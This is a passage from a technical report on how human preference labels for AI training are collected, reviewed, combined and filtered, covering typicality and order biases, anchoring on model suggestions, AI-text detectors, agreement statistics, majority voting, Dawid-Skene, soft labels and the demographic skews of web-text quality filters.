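People tend to like text that is easy to process, and may prefer the more conventional of two equally good answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators had rated both correctness and overall helpfulness, and kept only pairs with equal correctness. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a language model assigned to its wording before any post-training. The more typical answer tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. The weight on typicality was 0.57 with one language model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

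Their theory adds this liking to the reward:

r(x, a) = true quality + α × ln(starting probability of a)

When several answers are equally good, the trained model's probability of giving each one is then proportional to its starting probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose a model can open a story in two equally good ways and starts with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2, and the probability of the more common opening rises to 69%. If β is only 0.02, the power is 6, and the probability rises to 92%. This could explain why chatbots asked for a joke tend to tell the same few. The measured weights of 0.57 and 0.65 can't be used directly in this formula, because the researchers estimated them from the average probability per token, while the theory uses the probability of the whole answer.

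Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A predictable answer may be clearer or better organised, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from raters preferring answers that are actually better. The paper also finds that post-training makes an AI model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference, as a judge, for predictable writing by others.

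Zhang and colleagues' remedy is for users to ask the model for several answers with a probability for each, without changing the training data. In their tests, this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or slightly worse than, simply asking for all the answers at once.

### Order, fatigue and strain

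The order and format in which people see answers can change how they rate them. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 people rate pairs of chatbot answers, one answer after the other, as either text or speech. Participants rated the second answer higher by an estimated 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. Other research has found that people favour the first answer, so a lab can't assume the direction of the bias and correct for it in advance. Readers and listeners favoured the same answer for only 53 of 100 prompts, though some of that disagreement is noise, since each group had only about nine ratings per answer.

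Participants in the study showed no sign of fatigue. Over 20 pairs they worked faster, but their ratings did not drift. But a session involved only about 26 minutes of reading, and the researchers had removed anything distressing, so the result is weak evidence of how people would rate in the eighth hour of a shift or during a day spent on conversations about abuse.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, whose hypothesis about strained annotators came up in the section on recruiting, are concerned with these conditions. They predict that annotators under lasting strain will come to favour answers that immediately and unconditionally validate the user's feelings. In one of their examples, strain affects 20% of judgments and raises the preference for such answers in those judgments by 15 percentage points. The overall preference then rises from 50% to 53%, which adds about 0.12 to the reward difference.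 With β at 0.1, as in the length example, the odds of a validating answer would more than triple.

Shared working conditions would make the shift harder to detect. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation between judgments within each group is 0.1, their judgments contain about as much information as those of 48 independent people. This makes the estimate of the shift much less certain, though the shift itself stays the same size.

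All these values are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk measured no annotators. They propose giving 200 prompts, half of them about trauma or loneliness, to three successive versions of the open model Tulu 3 and counting the validating phrases in the answers. This could show that such phrases become more common during training, but not that strained annotators caused the change. GPT-4o, not human annotators, rated the newly generated comparisons used in Tulu 3's training. Testing whether strain has this effect would require records of which annotator judged which answers, and when. If an annotator's preferences stayed stable through a work shift after accounting for the topics, the hypothesis would become less plausible.

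Public voting sites have further problems that a lab can control more easily. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, notes that a fast reply may seem more reliable and that the opening of an answer can influence the vote too much. Showing both finished answers at the same time removes the difference in speed.

### Countermeasures

**Randomising the order** of the answers takes almost no effort. Suppose second place is worth 0.2 points and the two answers are equally good. Annotators then choose a given answer 55% of the time when it comes second and 45% when it comes first, which averages 50%. Each label is still biased, but on average the bias favours neither answer. If the lab also records the order, it can measure the effect, as Broukhim and colleagues did. Randomising matters most when a lab compares a new model with an old one, because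 a fixed order would give one model the advantage in every pair.

Length-matched pairs stop annotators from using length as a shortcut, but they also leave out cases where the longer answer is better because it is longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which balancing the data by length weakened the link between length and reward. The reward model also became worse at predicting preferences overall, and its failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. The paper argues that correcting a single bias can push training towards exploiting others. It is safer to use matched pairs to measure the effect of length, as the researchers did with the lawyers, and to keep pairs of unequal length for prompts that call for detail.

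**A "no preference" option** lets annotators declare a tie instead of choosing a winner arbitrarily. Broukhim and colleagues' participants rated both answers before making that choice. Among those who read the answers, the two ratings differed by 3.3 points on average when they declared a tie and by 41.7 when they chose a winner, so they seem to have used the option sensibly. The option helps the reward model only if the lab trains on the ties, which OpenAI dropped for InstructGPT. In the earlier length example, suppose annotators call 60% of the equally good pairs ties and choose the longer answer in 55% of the rest. Dropping the ties leaves the learned reward for doubling the length at 0.2, while counting each tie as half a win for each answer reduces it to 0.08.

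**Repeated items** show how stable a preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and slight preferences were less stable than strong ones. The sample is small, with a margin of error of at least ten points either way, but the result suggests that a lab shouldn't treat every contradiction as carelessness, especially since removing inconsistent annotators can change whose views remain in the data. Repeated items can't reveal a constant bias, because an annotator who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice each time.

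## Reviewing the work and combining labels that disagree

Finished items go to reviewers, who correct some and reject others. When several annotators have labelled the same item, the developer must combine their answers into one record. Both steps remove mistakes, but they can also remove an honest minority view or a sound answer that looks unusual.

### Checks on tasks, datasets and contributors

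Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) describes review at three levels. AI reviewers check each annotation against the project's quality rules, sometimes by searching the web or by having several models debate the answer. Human experts handle the edge cases and set the standards. Scale AI tunes the AI reviewers' prompts on a set of ideal examples and deploys the reviewers only once they match human experts.

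Other programs examine the dataset as a whole. They measure its variety, difficulty, repetition and naturalness, and combine these into a score meant to predict how much the data will improve a model. A third set of checks covers the contributors, estimating whether a chatbot wrote their text, looking for signs of low effort, and matching people to projects.

Scale AI says the labs it works with accept 97% of its data on the first pass. This mostly shows that the items meet the specification. A lab that ordered chemistry questions could accept every item in a batch that contained no analytical chemistry, because each item would match the order. The figure also leaves out whatever Scale AI's own reviewers rejected before delivery. If they threw out every correct but unusual answer, the acceptance rate might even rise.

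Scale AI runs dataset checks because a dataset can have gaps even when every label is right. But part of this checking compares the data with reference sets, so a topic missing from both might not affect the score.

An AI reviewer can also match experts on average while misjudging rare items. Suppose 4% of items use an unusual but sound approach. A reviewer that rejects all of these, and otherwise decides exactly as an expert would, still agrees with the expert 96% of the time.

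AI reviewers may be better than the human reviewers a vendor could afford. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models' agreement with human annotators closely tracked the annotators' agreement with each other, on both easy and difficult tasks. 165 American crowd workers agreed with the same annotators less often than the models did.

The results were much worse for hate speech in Bangla. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 comments and found that small changes in the instructions could change the labels. Some of the larger models had F1 scores below 45% on sensitive categories. All 17 models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a vendor should still calibrate its AI reviewers separately for each language.

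### Reviewers who see a suggested answer first

Many projects now have people check labels that a model has proposed. These reviewers tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the effect with 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, the workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and COVID vaccines, choosing from 20 themes such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some groups saw labels that GPT-4 suggested, and a control group did not.

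| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of the five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with the majority's labels as the answer key | 0.47 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its apparent improvement came entirely from the change in the answer key. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the community. The control group applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while a group that saw suggestions applied it to 19.

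The workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster. They failed the test questions about as often as the control group, so the usual check for careless workers would not have caught the problem. Schroeder and colleagues did not test experts, who might resist suggestions better. They also had no independent answer key, and GPT-4 may sometimes have been right where the control group was wrong.

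Anchoring probably gets worse when correcting a label takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if it took extra effort. Reviewers are therefore biased towards approval when they can approve a label with one click but must write a reason for every change.

A vendor can ask for the reviewer's own label before showing the model's, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did. Comparing the two labels afterwards is still useful, because the model caught some cases that people had overlooked. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a cheaper compromise, in which reviewers see the model's suggestion but have to pick a label from the full list instead of clicking "approve" or "reject". This makes agreeing about as much work as disagreeing, though reviewers have still seen the model's answer.

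### Spam and chatbot text

Review can also miss a lot of bad work. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* relays an Inc. report on internal documents from a Scale AI project for Google. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors to a programme meant for experts submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot. Former contractors said many of these people still got paid, and that some who were caught came back using a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

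Some memos told staff to refuse or remove contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such a rule excludes honest annotators along with spammers, so the data lack the knowledge the honest annotators would have contributed. Scale AI told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers.

Text from chatbots is harder to recognise than gibberish. Dzieza reports that all data companies forbid annotators to use AI, because the companies sell verified human expertise. Their employees say they struggle constantly to keep AI text out.

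Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers about the same problem. Of 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed chatbot text. This is probably an undercount, since more experienced researchers noticed it more often, and earlier studies cited in the survey suggest that about a third of crowd workers use chatbots for writing tasks. Most of the 44 relied on writing style and suspiciously fast work to spot it, and only five used a detection program. Six kept the suspect answers in their data without marking them.

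Judging by style is risky when annotators write in a second language. An AI-detection program might be fairer, but error rates vary widely. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers. The manuscripts in the table date from before ChatGPT, so nearly every flag was an error. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of commercial detectors on 495 passages by well-known authors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used published abstracts, both in their original form and after a model had polished the prose.

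| Text | Detector | Flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-native manuscripts, 2018–2022 (Park and colleagues) | Binoculars | 0.0% |
| | Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% |
| | RADAR | 88.3% |
| | Log-rank | 100.0% |
| Well-known authors, before 2022 (Epoch AI) | Pangram, GPTZero | 0% |
| | Originality.ai | 4% |
| Abstracts, 2013–2015 (Karr and colleagues) | Pangram, GPTZero | 0% |
| The same abstracts, polished by a model | GPTZero | 38% |
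| | Pangram | 64% |

The best commercial detectors rarely flag text that a person wrote without help. Pangram reports a false-alarm rate of 0.032% for non-native English and 0.01% for text in general, but these are the seller's own figures, and Epoch AI's well-known authors are not much like a chemist writing in her third language. False-alarm rates also depend on a detector's settings. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI and accepted less confident verdicts. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) finds that a single cut-off gives very different false-alarm rates for different kinds of text, and recommends calibrating separately for groups such as non-native writers.

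Honest annotators are probably most at risk of being flagged if they write their own answer and then ask a chatbot to improve the English. The vendor may have forbidden this, but a chemist who does it has still supplied her own chemistry, which is lost if her answer is discarded. The model in Karr and colleagues' experiment rewrote the prose fairly freely, so asking a chatbot to correct only the grammar might trigger fewer flags.

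Even a low error rate adds up for people who submit a lot of work. In a comparison that Pangram published, the rival detector Turnitin wrongly flagged 1.4% of texts by non-native writers. If errors at that rate were independent, someone who submitted 100 honest answers would have a 76% chance of at least one false flag. At Pangram's rate the chance would be 3%. Real errors probably cluster among people with a certain writing style, so fewer annotators would be affected, but some would be flagged repeatedly. A vendor that removes people at the first flag will lose some honest annotators because of how they write. Vendors can check drafts and revision history first, as Karr and colleagues recommend for students.

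### Planted questions and Cohen's kappa

Vendors also test annotators with planted questions, which are items with known answers mixed into the ordinary work. A few such questions give only a rough idea of someone's accuracy. Suppose the pass mark is 80%. With ten questions, 93% of annotators who are right nine times in ten will pass, but so will 38% of those who are right seven times in ten. With 50 questions, the figures are 99% and 8%. The questions also need undisputed answers, so they show little about how someone handles a contested case.

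When nobody knows the right answer, a vendor can measure how often two annotators agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two reviewers who accept nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In the invented example below, two reviewers each check 100 items and split their disagreements evenly.

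| | Both accept | Both reject | Disagree | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good items | 80 | 4 | 16 | 84% | 79% | 0.24 |
| Half good, half bad | 42 | 42 | 16 | 84% | 50% | 0.68 |

In the first row, each reviewer accepts 88 items, so chance agreement is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 79%. Kappa is much lower than in the second row, even though both pairs of reviewers disagree equally often. A vendor that requires a kappa of 0.6 on every project would reject the first pair's work partly because the batch contained few bad items.

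Kappa is also easy to raise by dropping difficult items. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), a radiologist and two trainees graded 50 knee X-rays for arthritis. Their kappa for whether arthritis was present, calculated with a version for more than two people, was 0.381. The panel then judged 23 of the images to be indeterminate, and excluding those raised kappa to 0.517, although the graders had not become better at reading X-rays.

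Dropping the images also changed the balance of positive and negative images. According to the original labels, half of the 50 images showed arthritis. Of the 27 that remained, the panel classed 21 as positive and 6 as negative, partly because it had reclassified five negative images as positive. The smaller set would give a model too high a proportion of arthritis cases and no borderline cases to train on.

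### What a majority vote does to a minority view

The usual way to combine labels is to take the majority. If a share p of annotators holds a view, and the lab draws three at random for each item, the chance that this view wins is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

Suppose 30% of annotators prefer a short answer to a detailed one, and three annotators chosen at random label each item. The short answer wins a majority vote on 21.6% of items (3 × 0.09 × 0.7 + 0.027). All three annotators choose the short answer on 2.7% of items (0.3³) and the detailed one on 34.3% (0.7³), so if the lab keeps only unanimous items, the short answer wins on 7.3% of them (2.7 / 37).

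The last column of the table gives the score difference that a reward model would learn from these labels, calculated with the formula in the previous section.

| Rule | Items kept | Labels with the minority's preference | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator per item | 100% | 30.0% | 0.85 |
| Majority of three | 100% | 21.6% | 1.29 |
| Majority of five | 100% | 16.3% | 1.64 |
| All three agree | 37% | 7.3% | 2.54 |
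| All five agree | 17% | 1.4% | 4.24 |

Combining labels can reduce errors when disagreements come from mistakes. Suppose each annotator misreads an X-ray 30% of the time, independently of the others. Taking the majority label of three annotators cuts the error rate to 21.6%. Keeping only the X-rays on which all three agree cuts it to 7.3% among those kept. Whether either rule improves the data depends on whether the question has a right answer, which nobody can tell from the votes alone.

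Some datasets lose many items in review. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students in computer science wrote criteria for judging pairs of answers, then labelled which answer met each criterion better. The researchers discarded 23% of the samples because the criteria were invalid, and then 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted. This left 3,725 samples, a little under two thirds of the original set.

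Omitting the disputed cases is strange for a project that set out to capture the variety of people's preferences. But the annotators were judging against a stated criterion and could declare a tie, so more of their disagreements were probably mistakes than if they had simply chosen the answer they liked. Because this is a test set, the omission affects which reward models look good, since a model that handled disputed cases badly would lose no points for it.

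### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

A majority vote counts every annotator equally. The Dawid-Skene algorithm, which two statisticians published in 1979, estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights the votes accordingly, without an answer key. It works as follows:

1. Take the majority label of each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how common each label is, and how often each annotator gives each label when a given label is true.
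3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the first guesses, until the numbers settle.

In step 3, the probability that label k is true for an item is proportional to

how common k is × the chance that each annotator would give the label they gave if k were true

with the chances for all annotators multiplied together.

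Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla mark 1,000 chatbot answers as safe or harmful. Half of the answers are harmful, and each person is as accurate on harmful answers as on safe ones. All three agree on 610 answers. Ana is outvoted on 70, Ben on 160 and Carla on 160. If the majority label is taken as correct, Ana is right 93% of the time and Ben and Carla are each right 84% of the time.

Now take an answer that Ana marked harmful and the others marked safe. The odds that it is harmful are

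(0.93 / 0.07) × (0.16 / 0.84) × (0.16 / 0.84) = 0.48

which is a probability of 33%. The algorithm then re-estimates everyone's accuracy, giving Ana partial credit for such answers. After the second round the probability is 40%. The estimates eventually settle at 95% accuracy for Ana and 80% for the others, and the probability that the answer is harmful reaches 54%. Ana now wins against two people who disagree with her.

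The gain here is small. Ana is right on about 38 of the 70 answers and the majority is right on 32, so the lab gets six more correct labels per 1,000. The method helps more when annotators' skill varies more, and its accuracy estimates can help the lab decide whom to train.

An algorithm that weights votes by each annotator's estimated accuracy assumes that every item has one correct label, which causes problems on contested questions. Suppose ten annotators agree on 80 of 100 items, but three of them consistently take a different view of the other 20. The algorithm will treat those three as about 80% accurate and the rest as nearly perfect. Their votes will then count for less on every item, including those they label as well as anyone else.

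The basic version also assumes that annotators err independently. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, all three miss the same error 0.1% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three could miss it 10% of the time, and the algorithm would count their agreement as strong evidence. *JABER* (2026) proposes a method that allows for possible shared bias between human and AI reviewers when deciding, for each item, whether to accept the label, request another check, replace the label, send it to an arbitrator or leave it unresolved.

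### Which disagreement is noise

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation, published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, and argue in *The Consensus Trap* for keeping disagreement. They argue that developers treat annotators as faulty sensors and remove differences that come from people's lives and cultures. Agreement scores make this worse, because the easiest way to raise them is to remove the people or items that cause disagreement. In one study they cite, changing who sat on a simulated jury changed 14% of decisions about which comments were toxic. They also describe annotators who guess what the client wants because they fear losing their pay, so even unanimous labels may hide disagreement.

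Some disagreement comes from people clicking at random, and keeping those labels distorts the record of what annotators think. Suppose 10% of annotators consider a joke harmful, but one label in five is effectively random, with either answer equally likely. The data will then show 18% calling it harmful (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%), so a lab that kept every label to represent the minority view would make that minority look almost twice as large as it is.

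Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for this kind of noise by checking whether each annotator's ratings were consistent in two datasets where the same people had rated identical or similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of two wordings of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

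The researchers examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical material differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 25 cases, as with the greeting. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot, for example about whether a neutral answer on a celebrity was balanced or evasive. Four looked like misunderstandings of the task, and only one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled preference.

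Removing inconsistent annotators can bias the labels, because their inconsistency may not be random enough to average out. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings by 100 annotators, the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A safety model trained on the filtered labels could therefore be noticeably stricter.

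It is unclear which set of labels is better. An annotator who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so the test may favour people who rate everything as very harmful. The researchers also compared only seven pairs of prompts in PluriHarms. In four of these, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so some of the differences they counted may have been sound judgment. On the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of the ratings still differed by more than 30 points, so the inconsistency is real. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

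Repeating items is still a practical way to separate consistent disagreement from inconsistent answers. If someone repeatedly gives the same minority answer, the lab should keep it. If the person's answers change each time, the lab can give them less weight, and if many people's answers change on the same item, the question probably needs rewriting. Annotators' demographics and politics are little help here, since they explained almost none of the inconsistency. Repeated items won't reveal constant habits, such as a different understanding of "helpful", so someone has to ask the annotators what they mean by the word.

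Munir and colleagues recommend letting annotators discuss disputed items and record their reasons. This can reveal context that a vote would miss, but the outcome of a group discussion is partly random. In Baltay and colleagues' panel, X-rays with identical individual grades could receive different agreed grades after discussion.

### Training on the full spread of labels

Instead of choosing a winner, a lab can record the share of annotators who gave each label and train a model to predict those shares. This record is called a soft label. If seven of ten people call a comment harmful, the soft label is 70% harmful and 30% harmless. Training then minimises

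−0.7 × ln(predicted chance of harmful) − 0.3 × ln(predicted chance of harmless)

The loss is lowest when the model gives the majority label a probability of exactly 70%. Keeping only the majority label changes the 0.7 to 1 and the 0.3 to 0, so training pushes the prediction towards 100%.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition that tests such methods on four datasets. One task is to predict each item's soft label, and the other is to predict each annotator's answer. For the first task, the organisers compare the whole predicted distribution with the real one, because a model that always predicts the majority label could score well on ordinary accuracy.

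The two tasks are related. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a language model examples of an annotator's earlier labels and had it predict that person's next ones. Adding up the predictions for individuals gave competitive soft labels. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a technique that helps with mathematics and similar problems, in which a model generates several answers, another model scores the reasoning in each, and the best is kept. Those gains did not yet carry over to predicting disagreement, possibly because a judge that looks for correct reasoning has little basis for choosing when several answers are reasonable.

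These results show that models can learn how people disagree, at least on the kinds of text in the competition, but not that a chatbot trained with such labels treats minorities better. In the example of short and detailed answers, a reward model trained on every individual vote learns a score difference of 0.85, which correctly represents the 70–30 split. But if developers then train the language model with β at 0.1, as in the previous section, it will give the majority's preferred answer more than 99.9% of the time. To benefit from the soft label, developers would have to use it differently, for example by training the chatbot to ask how much detail the user wants.

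Soft labels also need more annotators per item. If 30% of people hold a view, a group of three has a 34% chance of including none of them, and a group of ten has a 3% chance. Three labels per item can still give the right average over thousands of similar items, but they can't show which items are contested. A lab could start with three labels and buy seven more only where those disagree, but it would miss about a third of the items with a 30% minority, because all three annotators would hold the majority view.

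Storing every annotator's original label costs very little once the lab has paid for it. The lab can then use the majority label for a question of chemistry, keep the full spread of labels for a question of taste, and later change which questions it treats each way. If it saved only the majority label, it would have to pay for the labelling again to recover the spread.

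## Filtering the collected data for quality

After review, items usually pass through automatic filters. One script may delete very short answers, another may look for duplicates, and a model may score every item so the lab can drop those with low scores. Companies publish little about what these filters remove from annotators' work. There is much more evidence about what filters remove from the general text that models learn from before post-training, most of which comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Developers use largely the same kinds of filter on annotators' work and general text.

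Even for web text, developers now publish less evidence about filtering. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on English language models. Some earlier developers released their data both with and without filtering. Recent reports often give only a few general sentences about it, and those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 don't describe how the developers filtered out harmful text, if they did.

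### Hand-written rules and duplicate removal

The makers of C4, a widely used training set, filtered web pages with simple rules. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), they started with Common Crawl pages from April 2019 and deleted every line that had fewer than three words or didn't end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. They also deleted every page with fewer than five sentences and every page that a language detector was less than 99% sure was English. These and a few similar rules cut 1.1 billion pages to 395 million.

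These rules encode a programmer's idea of quality, which is English prose in complete sentences. They remove menus and error messages, but also poems, ingredient lists and chat. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) points out that punctuation rules fail in languages without sentence-final punctuation, and that word-length rules make no sense in languages without spaces between words. Thai normally has neither. The rules can do harm in English too. The paper cites a study in which standard rules removed 18% of the high-quality text, and switching them off for high-quality pages improved the trained model.

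Filters also remove duplicates, so that a model sees each text only once. Programs find near-copies by comparing short sequences of words. Suppose two 60-word questions ask what happens when a chemist adds extra sodium hydroxide to a salt solution, and they differ only in one word, "zinc" or "magnesium". Each question contains 58 three-word sequences, and the two share 55 of the 61 distinct sequences, or 90%. A filter that deletes anything over 80% similar would keep only one of them. But the questions have different answers, because only zinc hydroxide dissolves in the extra sodium hydroxide, and seeing both would have taught the model that the choice of metal matters.

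### Word blocklists

C4's developers also removed every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene terms, which had been compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. The list includes "sex", which is reasonable to block from suggestions but less reasonable as grounds for removing pages about medicine. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 31% of the pages were in largely sexual groups, and other groups covered science, health, law and politics.

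The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual. The list therefore removed mostly what its users wanted to remove, but it also removed legislative debates about same-sex marriage.

The list also removed long pages disproportionately, because they have more chances to contain a listed word. It removed about 8% of the remaining pages but 21% of the text, so the removed pages averaged roughly 1,400 tokens and the pages that were kept about 430.

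The best-known result is that the list removed 42% of the pages that a classifier identified as African American English (a dialect many Black Americans speak), 32% of those identified as Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% of those identified as White-aligned English. By the selection formula, this step cut the ratio of African American to White-aligned English by 38% (1 − 0.58 / 0.938).

But the blocklist explains only part of the shortage, because the dialect was already almost absent from C4 before the blocklist was applied. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) measured the dialect in 12 public training sets and found that it made up 0.11% of C4's pages before the blocklist and 0.07% after.

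Both studies used the same dialect classifier, which was trained on tweets and makes many mistakes on web pages. Native speakers who checked C4 texts found features of the dialect in 45% of those the classifier had given a probability of 50 to 60%, but in only 23% of those it had given a probability above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names, so the 42% removal rate partly reflects the removal of pages about hip-hop.

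Developers sometimes borrow lists from even less related uses. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes using about 3.7 million web addresses from a list that schools usually use to control what pupils can open. The list includes some social networks because their users may post adult material. A lab that deletes everything on the list applies a school's standard of suitability to a model for adults.

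### Classifiers trained on "good" examples

A quality classifier learns to distinguish text that the developer considers good from random web text. It then scores every page, and the developer keeps those with high scores. For GPT-3, OpenAI's good examples were Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had shared and at least three others had upvoted.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, tended to score higher. Compared with opinion pieces about food, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by about 5 points, while doubling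 the length raised it by 9. The filter's scores didn't match other measures of quality, such as accuracy ratings of news outlets.

These preferences come from the people who wrote and chose the good examples. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were between 18 and 29. In a public copy of the Reddit-based collection, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the pages, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top. The newspaper study's demographic data describe schools and neighbourhoods, so it can't show how the filter treats individual students. The study also covers only schools that used a particular website template.

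A different set of good examples can reverse a bias. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a classifier trained on OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, that gave higher scores to shorter texts. The researchers had to retrain it on longer examples. They also found that such filters help by removing the worst text, and that the remaining pages don't particularly resemble the good examples. If so, a loose threshold might bring much of the benefit with less bias.

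Many developers now use language models to judge the quality of text. For the dataset FineWeb-Edu, a large model rated a sample of pages for educational value, and a small classifier trained to predict those ratings then scored the rest. Idahl and colleagues note that this method favours education, history and science over entertainment, business and travel. A closely reasoned legal analysis may also score badly because it doesn't teach the way a textbook does.

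Filtering FineWeb to make FineWeb-Edu cut the share of African American English to roughly a thirtieth, from about 0.03% to 0.0009%. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of texts in African American English and White Mainstream English. Thirteen gave lower scores to African American English. Two of the other three used Wikipedia among their examples of good text, so a filter's skew is hard to guess from the examples it uses.

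Keeping more of this text would not be enough to represent the dialect accurately. Native speakers judged that 51% of the filtered C4 texts with features of the dialect were probably not written by native speakers. Some were marketing posts from company accounts. Even with more text, a model trained on such examples could learn a caricature of the dialect.

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on Common Crawl samples from August 2024 and counted how many mentions of people with Wikipedia pages each filter removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people from former colonies and some minorities in Western countries.

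| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The paper's conclusion that filtering affects women most holds for the word list and the toxicity classifier, but the two quality filters removed more mentions of men than of women. The quality filters also removed far more text than the other two, so a developer who used a word list and a quality filter would probably end up with a higher share of mentions of women than before, though perhaps fewer pages on subjects such as women's health.

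Less is known about other languages. Idahl and colleagues labelled text in six European languages that had all gone through the same pipeline, and found that quality and the amount of marketing differed clearly between languages, so a single threshold could be too strict for one and too lenient for another. They checked their labels against another AI model rather than people, and haven't yet tested whether filtering with the labels improves training. For Arabic, *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) had a language model rate 100,000 web pages to train an educational filter, and says that large studies of such filtering in Arabic remain limited.

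### Training on everything

Developers could avoid these skews more easily if they could stop filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tests whether they can. Its title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. The researchers took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it.

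| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Pages that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these three filters and similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
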